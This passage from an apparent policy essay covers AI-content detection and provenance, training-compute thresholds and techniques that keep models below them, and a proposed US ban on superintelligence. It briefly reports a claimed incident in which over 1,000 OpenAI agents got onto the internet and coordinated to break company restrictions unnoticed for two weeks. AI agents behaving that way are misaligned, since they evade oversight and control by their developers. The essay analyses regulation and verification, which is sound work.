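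A watermark is a hidden signal that a company adds to its own output. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's system, in which an encoder slightly alters the finished image and a matching decoder later looks for the alteration. Finding the mark is good evidence that a participating company's tool made or edited the image, although *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) warns that false positives and forgeries are possible.

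Failing to find a watermark shows much less than finding one, because many generators don't add one. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) checked images shared on X. None of the non-AI images carried the SynthID mark, but neither did most of the AI images. The 36 marked images began to appear only on 25 April 2026, while OpenAI was introducing the mark. Coverage is growing quickly. *Dream machine* (2026) puts the number of marked items at over 100 billion by May 2026 and lists OpenAI, ElevenLabs and Kakao among the companies that SynthID now covers. But *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) notes that schemes that depend on the generator's maker fail when people run open-source tools on their own computers.

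A content credential is a signed record of a file's origin and edits. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A camera or program writes the record and signs it with a secret key, and software can check whether anyone has changed the record or the protected parts of the file. A valid signature shows who vouched for the history, but the history could still be false, or a photographed scene could have been staged.

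Credentials are also easily lost, often because a website strips them when it processes an upload. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats a credential as evidence but infers nothing from a missing one. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that to discourage people from removing credentials, a platform would have to treat every file without one as suspect. That rule would be overbroad, since nearly all old photographs lack credentials.

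Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues independently analyzed the security of the C2PA standard in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) and found that it does not yet meet its own security goals. Approved checking tools sometimes contradict each other about the same file, and some credentials expire. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 but failed it a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues call the standard promising but advise against relying on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

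Young and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA, are more hopeful. They recommend linking a signed credential to a watermark so that a checker can recover the credential after someone strips it from the file. But they too conclude that no method is foolproof. California's AI Transparency Act requires disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as this is technically feasible, and Young and colleagues say that such disclosures aren't currently feasible.

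### Detectors work much better on text than on images

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on 36,427 documents, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general model given a simple prompt, each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Carbon flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but a different study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), also found very few false alarms. In that study, Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, but it caught just 71% of AI texts in languages other than English.

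Error rates are harder to establish for newer material. On 1,000 news articles published after the models' release, the general models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of those that Pangram classified as human. Some of these flags may be correct, because nobody could confirm who had written the articles.

Mixed authorship is a bigger difficulty, because a rule has to define how much AI editing makes a text "AI-written" before anyone can verify whether it is. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even when the model changed about 2% of the words, whereas Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing. Looser definitions can also bring more false alarms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that the detector GPTZero produced about ten times as many false alarms on application essays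 from before ChatGPT when "mixed" verdicts and low-confidence results counted as AI use.

Some scientific conferences let reviewers use AI to polish their reviews but not to write them. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors could support such a rule. They took 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, had language models polish some of them, and had models write other reviews from scratch. Of the two detectors GPTZero and Pangram, Pangram identified 98.3% of the fully AI-written reviews and flagged none of the human ones, while GPTZero identified 95.8% and flagged 1%. But Pangram also classed 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI-written, and GPTZero 3.4%, although the rule allows polishing. At a conference with 75,000 reviews, a 3% error rate could mean 2,250 wrongful accusations.

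Under a ban on all AI use, the same flags would be correct, because polishing would break the rule. Polished reviews that the detector mistook for human ones would be minor violations that nobody caught. This is unusually direct evidence for premise 2, because a precise rule failed a test that a broad one would have come much closer to passing. But the broad rule would disadvantage reviewers who only wanted help with their grammar.

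Images are much harder to verify. Yu and colleagues ran 24 detectors on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The best overall, Gemini-3.8-Flash, detected 60% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. Ten detectors built specifically to analyse images detected 28% on average and wrongly flagged 12%. One of these, PE-518, had averaged 95% balanced accuracy on eight older benchmarks but scored 61% on this test. Balanced accuracy gives AI images and photographs equal weight, so guessing would score 50%. The test did not include the newest general models, such as Gemini 4 Carbon.

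Yu and colleagues found that nearly all of the 24 detectors they tested missed small edits. In 17 of 20 pairs of an edited image and its original, most detectors classified both as genuine. In one case, someone had used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it to show that a fire hazard was gone. None of the detectors classified both versions of that photograph correctly.

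Ordinary processing also makes detectors less accurate. For *REALIS* (2026), Gushchin, Abud and colleagues assembled 1.43 million images, with AI images from 42 generators, and applied 35 kinds of alteration such as compression and blurring. They scored detectors by how often they ranked a random AI image as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the hardest altered images, which included output from new commercial generators, the best conventional detector scored 0.55 as released, and the best one retrained on the *REALIS* data scored 0.75. Much of the loss came from false alarms on real images. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found a similar pattern in a combination of detectors. The combination misjudged 106 of 2,000 images, 66 of the errors were false alarms, and the misjudged files were markedly more compressed than the others.

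### Rare violations and false alarms

Suppose an enforcer checks 1,000 items, 100 of them made by AI, using a detector that catches 90% of AI-made items and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 90 AI-made items and 18 others, so one in six flagged items was not made by AI. If AI had made only 10 of the 1,000 items, the same detector would flag 9 of them and about 20 others, so about two in three flagged items would not be AI-made.

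The table applies the same arithmetic to some of the test results.

| Detector and material | AI items caught | False alarms | Innocent share of flagged items if AI made 10% | Innocent share if AI made 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 2% | 17% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon on English text (Desai and colleagues) | 97% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash on circulating images (Yu and colleagues) | 60% | 1.6% | 19% | 72% |
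| Average of ten image detectors (Yu and colleagues) | 28% | 12% | 79% | 98% |

Carbon's false-alarm rate comes from a single error, so the true rate could be several times higher. Even then, most texts it flagged would be AI-written. A teacher or editor could reasonably start an inquiry based on such a flag, but a platform that deleted every image its detector flagged would often delete real photographs.

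A second check reduces wrongful accusations only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Saha and colleagues warn that a writer's style may mislead a detector in every part of a long paper. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), earlier versions of two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, disagreed on 118 of 1,000 articles.

The same arithmetic applies to intent. If one in 10,000 people who ask a chatbot about software flaws is an attacker, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of honest users will flag about 100 of them for every attacker it could catch.

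### When unverifiability is only asserted

Critics can fairly object that supporters of broad rules often assert, without evidence, that nobody can tell the cases apart. This is no longer true of English prose. Desai and colleagues measured how often models correctly judged both who had written a text and who had supplied its ideas, and found that the figure rose from 27% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 91% for Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026. In May 2026, people mocked the literary magazine Granta for asking Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story, but Desai and colleagues think Granta was only a few months early.

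Doubts about verification can also be politically useful. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that these numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept and did not come from seismologists. Opponents of a ban could point to a real way of muffling underground explosions and assume the conditions most favorable to cheating. Similarly, someone who wants a broad AI rule can always imagine a case that a narrower rule would miss. Courts have also had to weigh such claims in disputes over whether prosecutors can tell real images of child abuse from virtual ones.

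To establish premise 2, a rule-maker should first say which fact officials need, how soon they need it and how many errors of each kind are tolerable. Someone other than the rule's supporters or a detector's seller should then test the available methods on the cases the rule would cover. For AI content, these include output from recent generators, compressed and edited files, languages other than English, and work by people who used AI in permitted ways. For intent, the test would compare honest and dishonest applicants using only what an official would see at the time. Daley recommends that the parties agree beforehand on the kinds of cheating to test for, disclose who is paying, let others repeat the tests and publish the range of uncertainty. Daley also wants short testing cycles because the technology changes so quickly, whereas scientists spent two decades preparing the monitoring system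 for the nuclear test ban.

The broad rule also needs testing, because its enforcers may depend on the same tools. If a ban covered all AI images instead of only deceptive ones, enforcers would not have to judge intent, but Gemini-3.8-Flash would still have missed 240 of the 600 images that Yu and colleagues collected.

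## Compute thresholds and how developers can stay below them

A rule about training compute doesn't depend on a developer's intent or on whether AI made a particular file, both of which are hard to verify. The enforcer only has to count the operations that went into training a model and compare the total with a number in the law. Compute thresholds are therefore a good test of premise 3, which requires that an enforcer can check whether something belongs to the class a rule covers and that the rule still works when people try to get around it.

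### Estimating training compute

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

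Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the 10²⁶ that American states use.

A developer chooses both numbers before training, so it can estimate the compute in advance. An outsider can also estimate it from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. The model in the example would need at least 19,000 of these chips for ten weeks, and more in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed. A cloud company that rents out the chips could make this estimate from its billing records without seeing the model.

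Neither method specifies which computation to count. Developers first pre-train a model in a long run on general data, then improve it by fine-tuning on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation. That advice is now dated because reinforcement learning has since become more important, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They give pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong.

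### The thresholds in law

By late 2026, the EU and three American states had compute thresholds in their statutes.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | From January 2026 |
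| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar, with 72 hours to report most incidents | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit | Partly from January 2027, fully from January 2028 |

The American laws resemble each other because New York and Illinois copied much of California's. New York's governor signed a broader RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments of March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois went further in July by becoming the first state to require outside audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. A bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives would put the 10²⁶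 threshold into federal law and stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers many more models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put three models above 10²⁶ (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more above 10²⁵. The true numbers may be higher, because outsiders can only count models they know enough about to estimate.

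The American laws also depend on the developer's size. Most of California's duties apply only if the model's training compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations and the developer had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. The revenue test is very easy to enforce, and it spares small companies and universities. But a start-up with billions from investors and few customers could train one of the largest models in the world and, without any technical trick, avoid most of the duties until its sales caught up. A large firm can't escape the duties by training its models in a small subsidiary, because California and New York both count the revenue of affiliated companies, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

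### Duties above the line, or a ban above it

All four laws impose duties on developers that cross a compute threshold, but allow them to continue training. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify* that California's law is meant to produce evidence about risks to inform later policy.

Some people want a cap instead. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes the proposed Global Compute Pause Button, in which tamper-proof chips would stop working after a set number of operations. Nobody has built such chips to the standard a treaty would need. Ansari cites one estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to get enough of them into use. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before the US Congress, would also forbid systems outright, though it defines them mainly by what they can do.

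A cap needs much better evidence than a duty trigger does, because a mistaken cap blocks a whole model instead of just adding paperwork. Heim and Koessler, among the most thorough defenders of compute thresholds, say that a crude measure should trigger lighter and less final requirements, and that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. They would allow a few precautions based on compute alone, as long as developers can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. Anyone who cites their work to support a cap at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ is therefore using it for a conclusion that Heim and Koessler reject.

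### The case for counting operations

The main argument for compute thresholds is that training compute tracks what a model can do. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used in training and a model's "loss", which measures the errors in its predictions. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue the wrong goals. More people also rely on them, so a failure affects more people.

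Other measures track danger more closely than compute does, but they aren't available as early. Regulators can count a model's users only after its release, and test its abilities only after training. By then a thief could already have copied it. A compute estimate lets the developer put strong security in place before training starts.

Early warning is also useful because abilities can appear unexpectedly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of arithmetic in GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Smaller versions scored close to zero, and then performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from how the tests are scored, since a nearly right answer gets no marks. This may not matter much to a regulator, because a nearly correct recipe for a weapon is also far less dangerous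 than a correct one.

Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game by using less of it. A developer could train a model to do badly on a particular benchmark and lose little of value, but if it uses less compute with the same methods, it gets a weaker model that gives the regulator less reason to worry. Using more compute also costs more money. They estimated in 2024 that chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, which excluded nearly all academics and small firms.

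The claim that outsiders can verify compute is so far mostly about what would be possible. Ansari finds that the EU, American and British approaches all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that none of these governments has an independent technical way to check them. In one set of experiments, software that monitored power use and network traffic recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. But those experiments took place under cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the software on people who disguise their training as something else.

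### A weak link to danger

Compute tracks risk only indirectly. It correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, and each step loses information. If each correlation were 0.8, with unrelated errors, compute and risk would correlate at only about 0.5. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy".

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, thinks compute thresholds are too crude to be a sound basis for policy. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that many of the techniques that improve models most add nothing to training compute. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill. He warned that small, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as the large ones the bill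 covered, and that the bill would give the public a false sense of security.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has a different objection, based on incentives. American banking law sets heavier rules for larger banks, which works tolerably well because banks generally want to grow. In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Ball points out that compute, by contrast, is a cost that firms try to reduce even without regulation, so a threshold gives them another reason to use less. For example, about a year after the original GPT-4 came out, Cohere released a model that outperformed it with roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters.

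Defenders of compute thresholds usually reply that nobody should expect a first filter to be accurate. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in an AI newsletter, describes a two-stage system in which the regulator requires tests for every model above the threshold and restricts a model only if the tests show that it is dangerous. Regulators in other fields often work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and does a full risk assessment only if it does.

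Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 20 of them above the compute threshold, and a proper safety test costs $1 million per model. Testing only those 20 costs $20 million, compared with $1 billion for testing all 1,000. If the only two dangerous models are above the threshold, this saves $980 million and both are still tested, along with 18 harmless ones. However, if one of the dangerous models is below the threshold, it won't be tested.

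So the reply answers the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. It is a much weaker answer to Hooker and Newsom, who worry about dangerous models below the threshold. The 2024 Transformer article responds to that worry by noting that the most capable language models had always been those trained with the most compute. That pattern has become harder to rely on. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", because so much now depends on what happens after training. Ansari still thinks thresholds are useful for initial screening.

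### Ways to stay below a threshold

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine four ways to get a more capable model without increasing total training compute. Pistillo also worked on the Institute for Law & AI's defence of thresholds. All four methods are real engineering techniques that developers have ordinary commercial reasons to use. No developer is known to have used one to avoid a legal duty.

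Fine-tuning is the simplest way to stay below a threshold. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to pre-train a model, then another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it with further training on general data. If the law counts each run separately, neither reaches 10²⁶, although together they total 1.1 × 10²⁶. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning makes a measurable difference to a model's general performance, of about 2%, once it uses 14.4% as much computation as the original training. They recommend counting it above 15%. President Biden's executive order left unclear whether fine-tuning counted, but later rules mostly close this loophole. California adds fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total, and according to the preamble to the EU's AI Act, all computation meant to improve a model before its release should count.

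Developers can also reuse existing models. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", and related methods use an old model to speed up the training of a new one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that these methods can cut training compute by up to about tenfold, which equals the gap between the American and European thresholds. Merging models may need even less computation. Ball describes how the Japanese company Sakana AI combined existing open models into one that beat each of them on benchmarks, with hardly any new computation.

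New York's original act covered any model that a developer had distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, but the legislature removed this clause in March 2026. CSIS connects the clause to the alarm over DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. DeepSeek had good reason to use less compute even without a threshold, because American export controls limited the chips that Chinese firms could buy. CSIS thinks the clause would not have worked for long, because developers might find other ways to make small models powerful, which a law that names only distillation would not cover. The EU counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which should include a teacher model's outputs, but the AI Act's preamble doesn't mention the far larger amount used to train the teacher.

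Model expansion means enlarging a small trained model and continuing to train it. It saves between 20% and 76% of the computation, so a model that would have taken 10²⁶ operations from scratch might take as few as 2.4 × 10²⁵, which is below the American thresholds but above the European one. The evidence shows only that this is technically possible. Even under a rule that adds up every stage of training, the total is still lower, because the developer did use less computation. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore suggest that regulators adjust the total for the saving. This would fix the proxy but lose its main advantage, because officials would have to estimate how many operations the developer would otherwise have needed instead of simply counting those used.

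The most important workaround is to let a model do more computation each time someone uses it, which adds nothing to the training total. The model can, for instance, reason at length or try a problem many times and choose the best answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much computation per answer can make up for about 100 times less in training. In mathematics and coding, the reduction in training computation can reach 1,000 to 10,000 times, with still more computation per answer. Companies already do this routinely because it improves results. Ansari found that neither the EU's Act nor the revoked American order attached any duty to computation at the time of use, and the state laws define a frontier model by its training.

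If an ordinary answer costs one cent, one produced with this workaround costs between $1 and $10. That is too much for a free chatbot with millions of users, but very little for someone who wants a few excellent answers about how to break into a bank's network. These laws are mainly about that kind of rare, deliberate misuse.

Spreading a training run over several data centres leaves the total compute unchanged and only makes it harder to see. Under the law, operations count wherever they take place, so a developer who leaves some out has broken it. Google DeepMind has published a method for training in several places at once, and large companies have a legitimate use for it because their chips are in different places. Detecting omitted operations is harder than prohibiting them. Ansari notes that a customer could split its work between cloud providers, each of which sees only its own share,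 and that software for recognising AI training does worse on divided runs. According to Transformer's article, secret training is very unlikely, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government with a good chance of getting caught. This argument was strong at that price, but it gets weaker as the price of training falls.

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7, released in early 2025, with just under 10²⁶ operations. Nothing indicates that Anthropic was trying to avoid a rule, and a developer's total can fall just below a threshold by chance. An outsider can therefore learn little about a developer's intent from such a total, even if it looks suspicious.

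No developer is known to have avoided the present duties, but this is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a cap. They have had little to gain from avoidance, and the largest of them already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. They would have much more reason to use each of these techniques if exceeding the threshold meant giving up the model.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Even if no one tries to avoid it, a threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous capability now takes C operations to reach, and better methods divide that amount by g each year. After t years it takes C/gᵗ. It falls to the threshold T when gᵗ = C/T, and so

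t = ln(C/T) / ln(g)

With C = 10²⁶, T = 10²⁵ and g = 3, t is 2.303/1.099, or about 2.1 years. After that, a developer could build the same capability without crossing the compute threshold.

The result depends heavily on g. The Institute for Law & AI cites research finding that better methods had the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. This makes g about 2.5 and t about 2.5 years. The estimate is some years old, and g may be higher now. If AI automated AI research, a possibility Ziosi and colleagues think California should prepare for, g would rise.

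| Yearly fall in required compute (g) | Years until a capability that takes 10²⁶ takes only 10²⁵ |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 |
| 5-fold | 1.4 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 |

The same formula can be used to express the savings from these workarounds as years of progress. At 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold saving from distillation equals two and a half years of progress, the largest saving from model expansion equals about a year and a half, and a hundredfold saving from extra computation when the model is used equals about five years.

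The Biden administration chose the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, when no model had reached it. If methods have improved at the rate above, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations then would take about 6 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the European threshold.

As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold covers more companies. People often confuse this with a fall in the number of operations that a capability takes, which cheaper chips do not change. Heim and Koessler report that the computation one dollar buys from AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites a projection by Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

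SB 1047 and the first version of New York's act applied only to models that had used more than 10²⁶ operations in training and cost more than $100 million in compute. A dollar threshold becomes outdated as prices change. Claude 3.7 cost only a few tens of millions of dollars, so a model with twice its training compute could have crossed 10²⁶ operations and still been exempt from both. New York later dropped its dollar threshold, along with the clause on distillation.

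A fixed compute threshold therefore increasingly catches harmless models as chips get cheaper and misses dangerous ones as methods improve. Raising it reduces the first problem but worsens the second, and lowering it does the reverse. Ball thinks regulators have two bad choices. If they raise the threshold with the frontier, they will cover only the biggest companies, which already test their models, while smaller ones reach the same capabilities a little later. If they leave it alone, they will supervise much of the industry.

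The EU and California give officials different powers to respond. The European Commission can change the threshold itself, and it can designate a model below 10²⁵ as a systemic risk. Developers above the threshold can also argue that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones. California's Department of Technology can only review the definitions each year and recommend changes. According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, an earlier draft let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered, but the legislature removed this power. Given a t of two or three years, a process that needs a new statute for each change will probably be late.

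Others would replace the compute threshold. Maldonado wants Congress to have a federal agency write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate large developers instead of particular models, so that distilling a model would not take it outside the rules. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Their definition keeps up with progress automatically, but it stops covering a model that falls more than a year behind, even if that model can still help someone make a biological weapon.

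As methods improve, a fixed threshold that triggers reporting duties brings regulators fewer of the reports they need, and a fixed cap lets developers legally build the capability it was meant to forbid. If methods improve 2.5-fold a year, a government that wanted to keep a capability that now takes 10²⁶ operations out of reach for ten years would have to set its cap at about 10²². The EU's lightest duties for general-purpose models begin at 10²³, so such a cap would forbid practically every language model people use today.

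## Bans on superintelligence and on traits that might lead to it

A law could avoid the ageing problem by forbidding a dangerous ability itself, however few operations it took to produce. Such a law would also cover a small model distilled from a large one. But establishing what a model can do is harder than adding up operations, and is usually possible only after training.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) in the US Congress. It would pause work on models above a compute threshold and permanently forbid systems with certain abilities. Superintelligence generally means AI that can outthink people in nearly every field. A British bill also seeks to ban it, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The American bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled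 Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it.

### What the bill forbids

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system counts as superintelligent if it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

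An earlier wording of the ban was broader. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that reasons about as well as a person. With the word "match" in it, the ban might have covered Astra.

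The bill also forbids less capable systems that have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen, who analysed the text for the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, explains that nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows any of six listed traits. Using such a system only inside a company counts as deploying it. The first trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. The list also includes hacking into computers and, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

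People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. For companies, the sponsors' summary lists a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to build a forbidden system, because the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. Recklessness in criminal law generally means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway.

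The pause would start at once and cover systems that take 10²⁵ or more operations to train. It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The EU's duties begin at the same threshold, and CSIS cites estimates that about eighteen models had passed it by May 2026.

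### When the developer doesn't know either

A company with the best intentions could build a superintelligent system without knowing whether it would stay under control. By contrast, someone who buys chips for a missile programme knows what they are for, even if the customs officer doesn't. Identity checks, interviews and penalties for lying may reveal a hidden purpose, but they can't establish whether a system would stay under control when nobody knows. Finding that out would require better ways of testing or designing AI.

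The five-premise argument still applies, because premise 2 requires only that an enforcer can't tell harmful cases from benign ones in time, whatever the cause. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) gives a good reason to accept premise 2 here. Aviation regulators can calculate risks from a long record of accidents and known faults, but advanced AI is new and may fail in ways that nobody can predict. A test for dangerous abilities can find only the dangers its designers thought of.

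The sponsors rely more on recent incidents. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. If a developer with full access to its own systems can miss this for that long, an outside inspector may well do worse. But better monitoring might have caught it sooner, so the incident is weaker evidence that nobody could ever verify safety.

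Premise 1, that the class does more harm than good, is harder to establish than it was for polluting firms, because nobody has seen what a superintelligence would do. Suppose it would do G units of good if it were safe and H units of harm if it weren't, and let p be the chance that it is unsafe. Building it is a bad bet when pH is greater than (1 − p)G, that is, when

p > G/(G + H)

If the harm would be ten times as large as the good, p has to exceed about 9%. If it would be a thousand times as large, 0.1% is enough. Someone who thinks human extinction is possible will therefore support a ban even if they expect things to go well. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the bill, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, considers an existential catastrophe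 the most likely outcome on the current path.

These two supporters see the ban's breadth differently. If every superintelligence that companies could now build would be disastrous, a ban on all of them is precise. If some would be safe but nobody can say which, the ban is deliberately overbroad, and it loses its justification once researchers can identify the safe ones. The bill's pause has a condition for ending, but its ban on superintelligence is permanent, so even if someone invented a reliable safety test, the ban would continue until Congress repealed it. A ban that lapsed once developers could pass an agreed test would better fit the case for deliberate overbreadth, although Congress would need to decide in advance what the test should prove.

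The bill's prison terms are also open to Michael Moore's objection that proxy crimes let a prosecutor avoid proving the real wrong. The objection is much stronger here than against a refused chip licence, because an engineer could go to prison for building a system that had done no harm and might never have done any.

### Models that already have the traits

Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. In their press release introducing the bill, the sponsors themselves said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research that produces smarter AI, both of which are on the bill's list.

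The first trait is less clear-cut than this suggests. In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If AI accounts for more than half of the increase from a pace of 1 to a pace of 2, Anthropic's pace without it would be between 1 and 1.5. AI therefore makes Anthropic's progress between 1.3 and 2 times as fast, or somewhat more if AI was already helping in the earlier period. A court would have to decide whether that counts as "greatly".

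Schlangen replies that "automate" needs no adverb, so a model that automates AI research is illegal even if it saves little time. But "automate the process" could mean all of the process or any part of it. METR's estimate doesn't show that models can run AI research without people. If automating any part counts, the ban covers every model that can write a usable training script.

Sanders might accept the objection and say that these models should be stopped. He calls it irresponsible to let companies make their products more advanced when their leaders admit to losing control. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model after altering it. However, a model that can't find a way into a computer system will also be worse at finding security holes for the system's owner to fix.

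This makes premise 4, which compares the harm averted with the lawful use lost, much harder to satisfy for the precursor ban than for the ban on superintelligence. The precursor ban could take away programming tools that people use every day, whereas a ban on superintelligence gives up benefits that nobody has had yet. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and said he hoped for medical breakthroughs, but a hospital's general-purpose assistant may well be able to write AI code too.

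### Which traits an inspector could check

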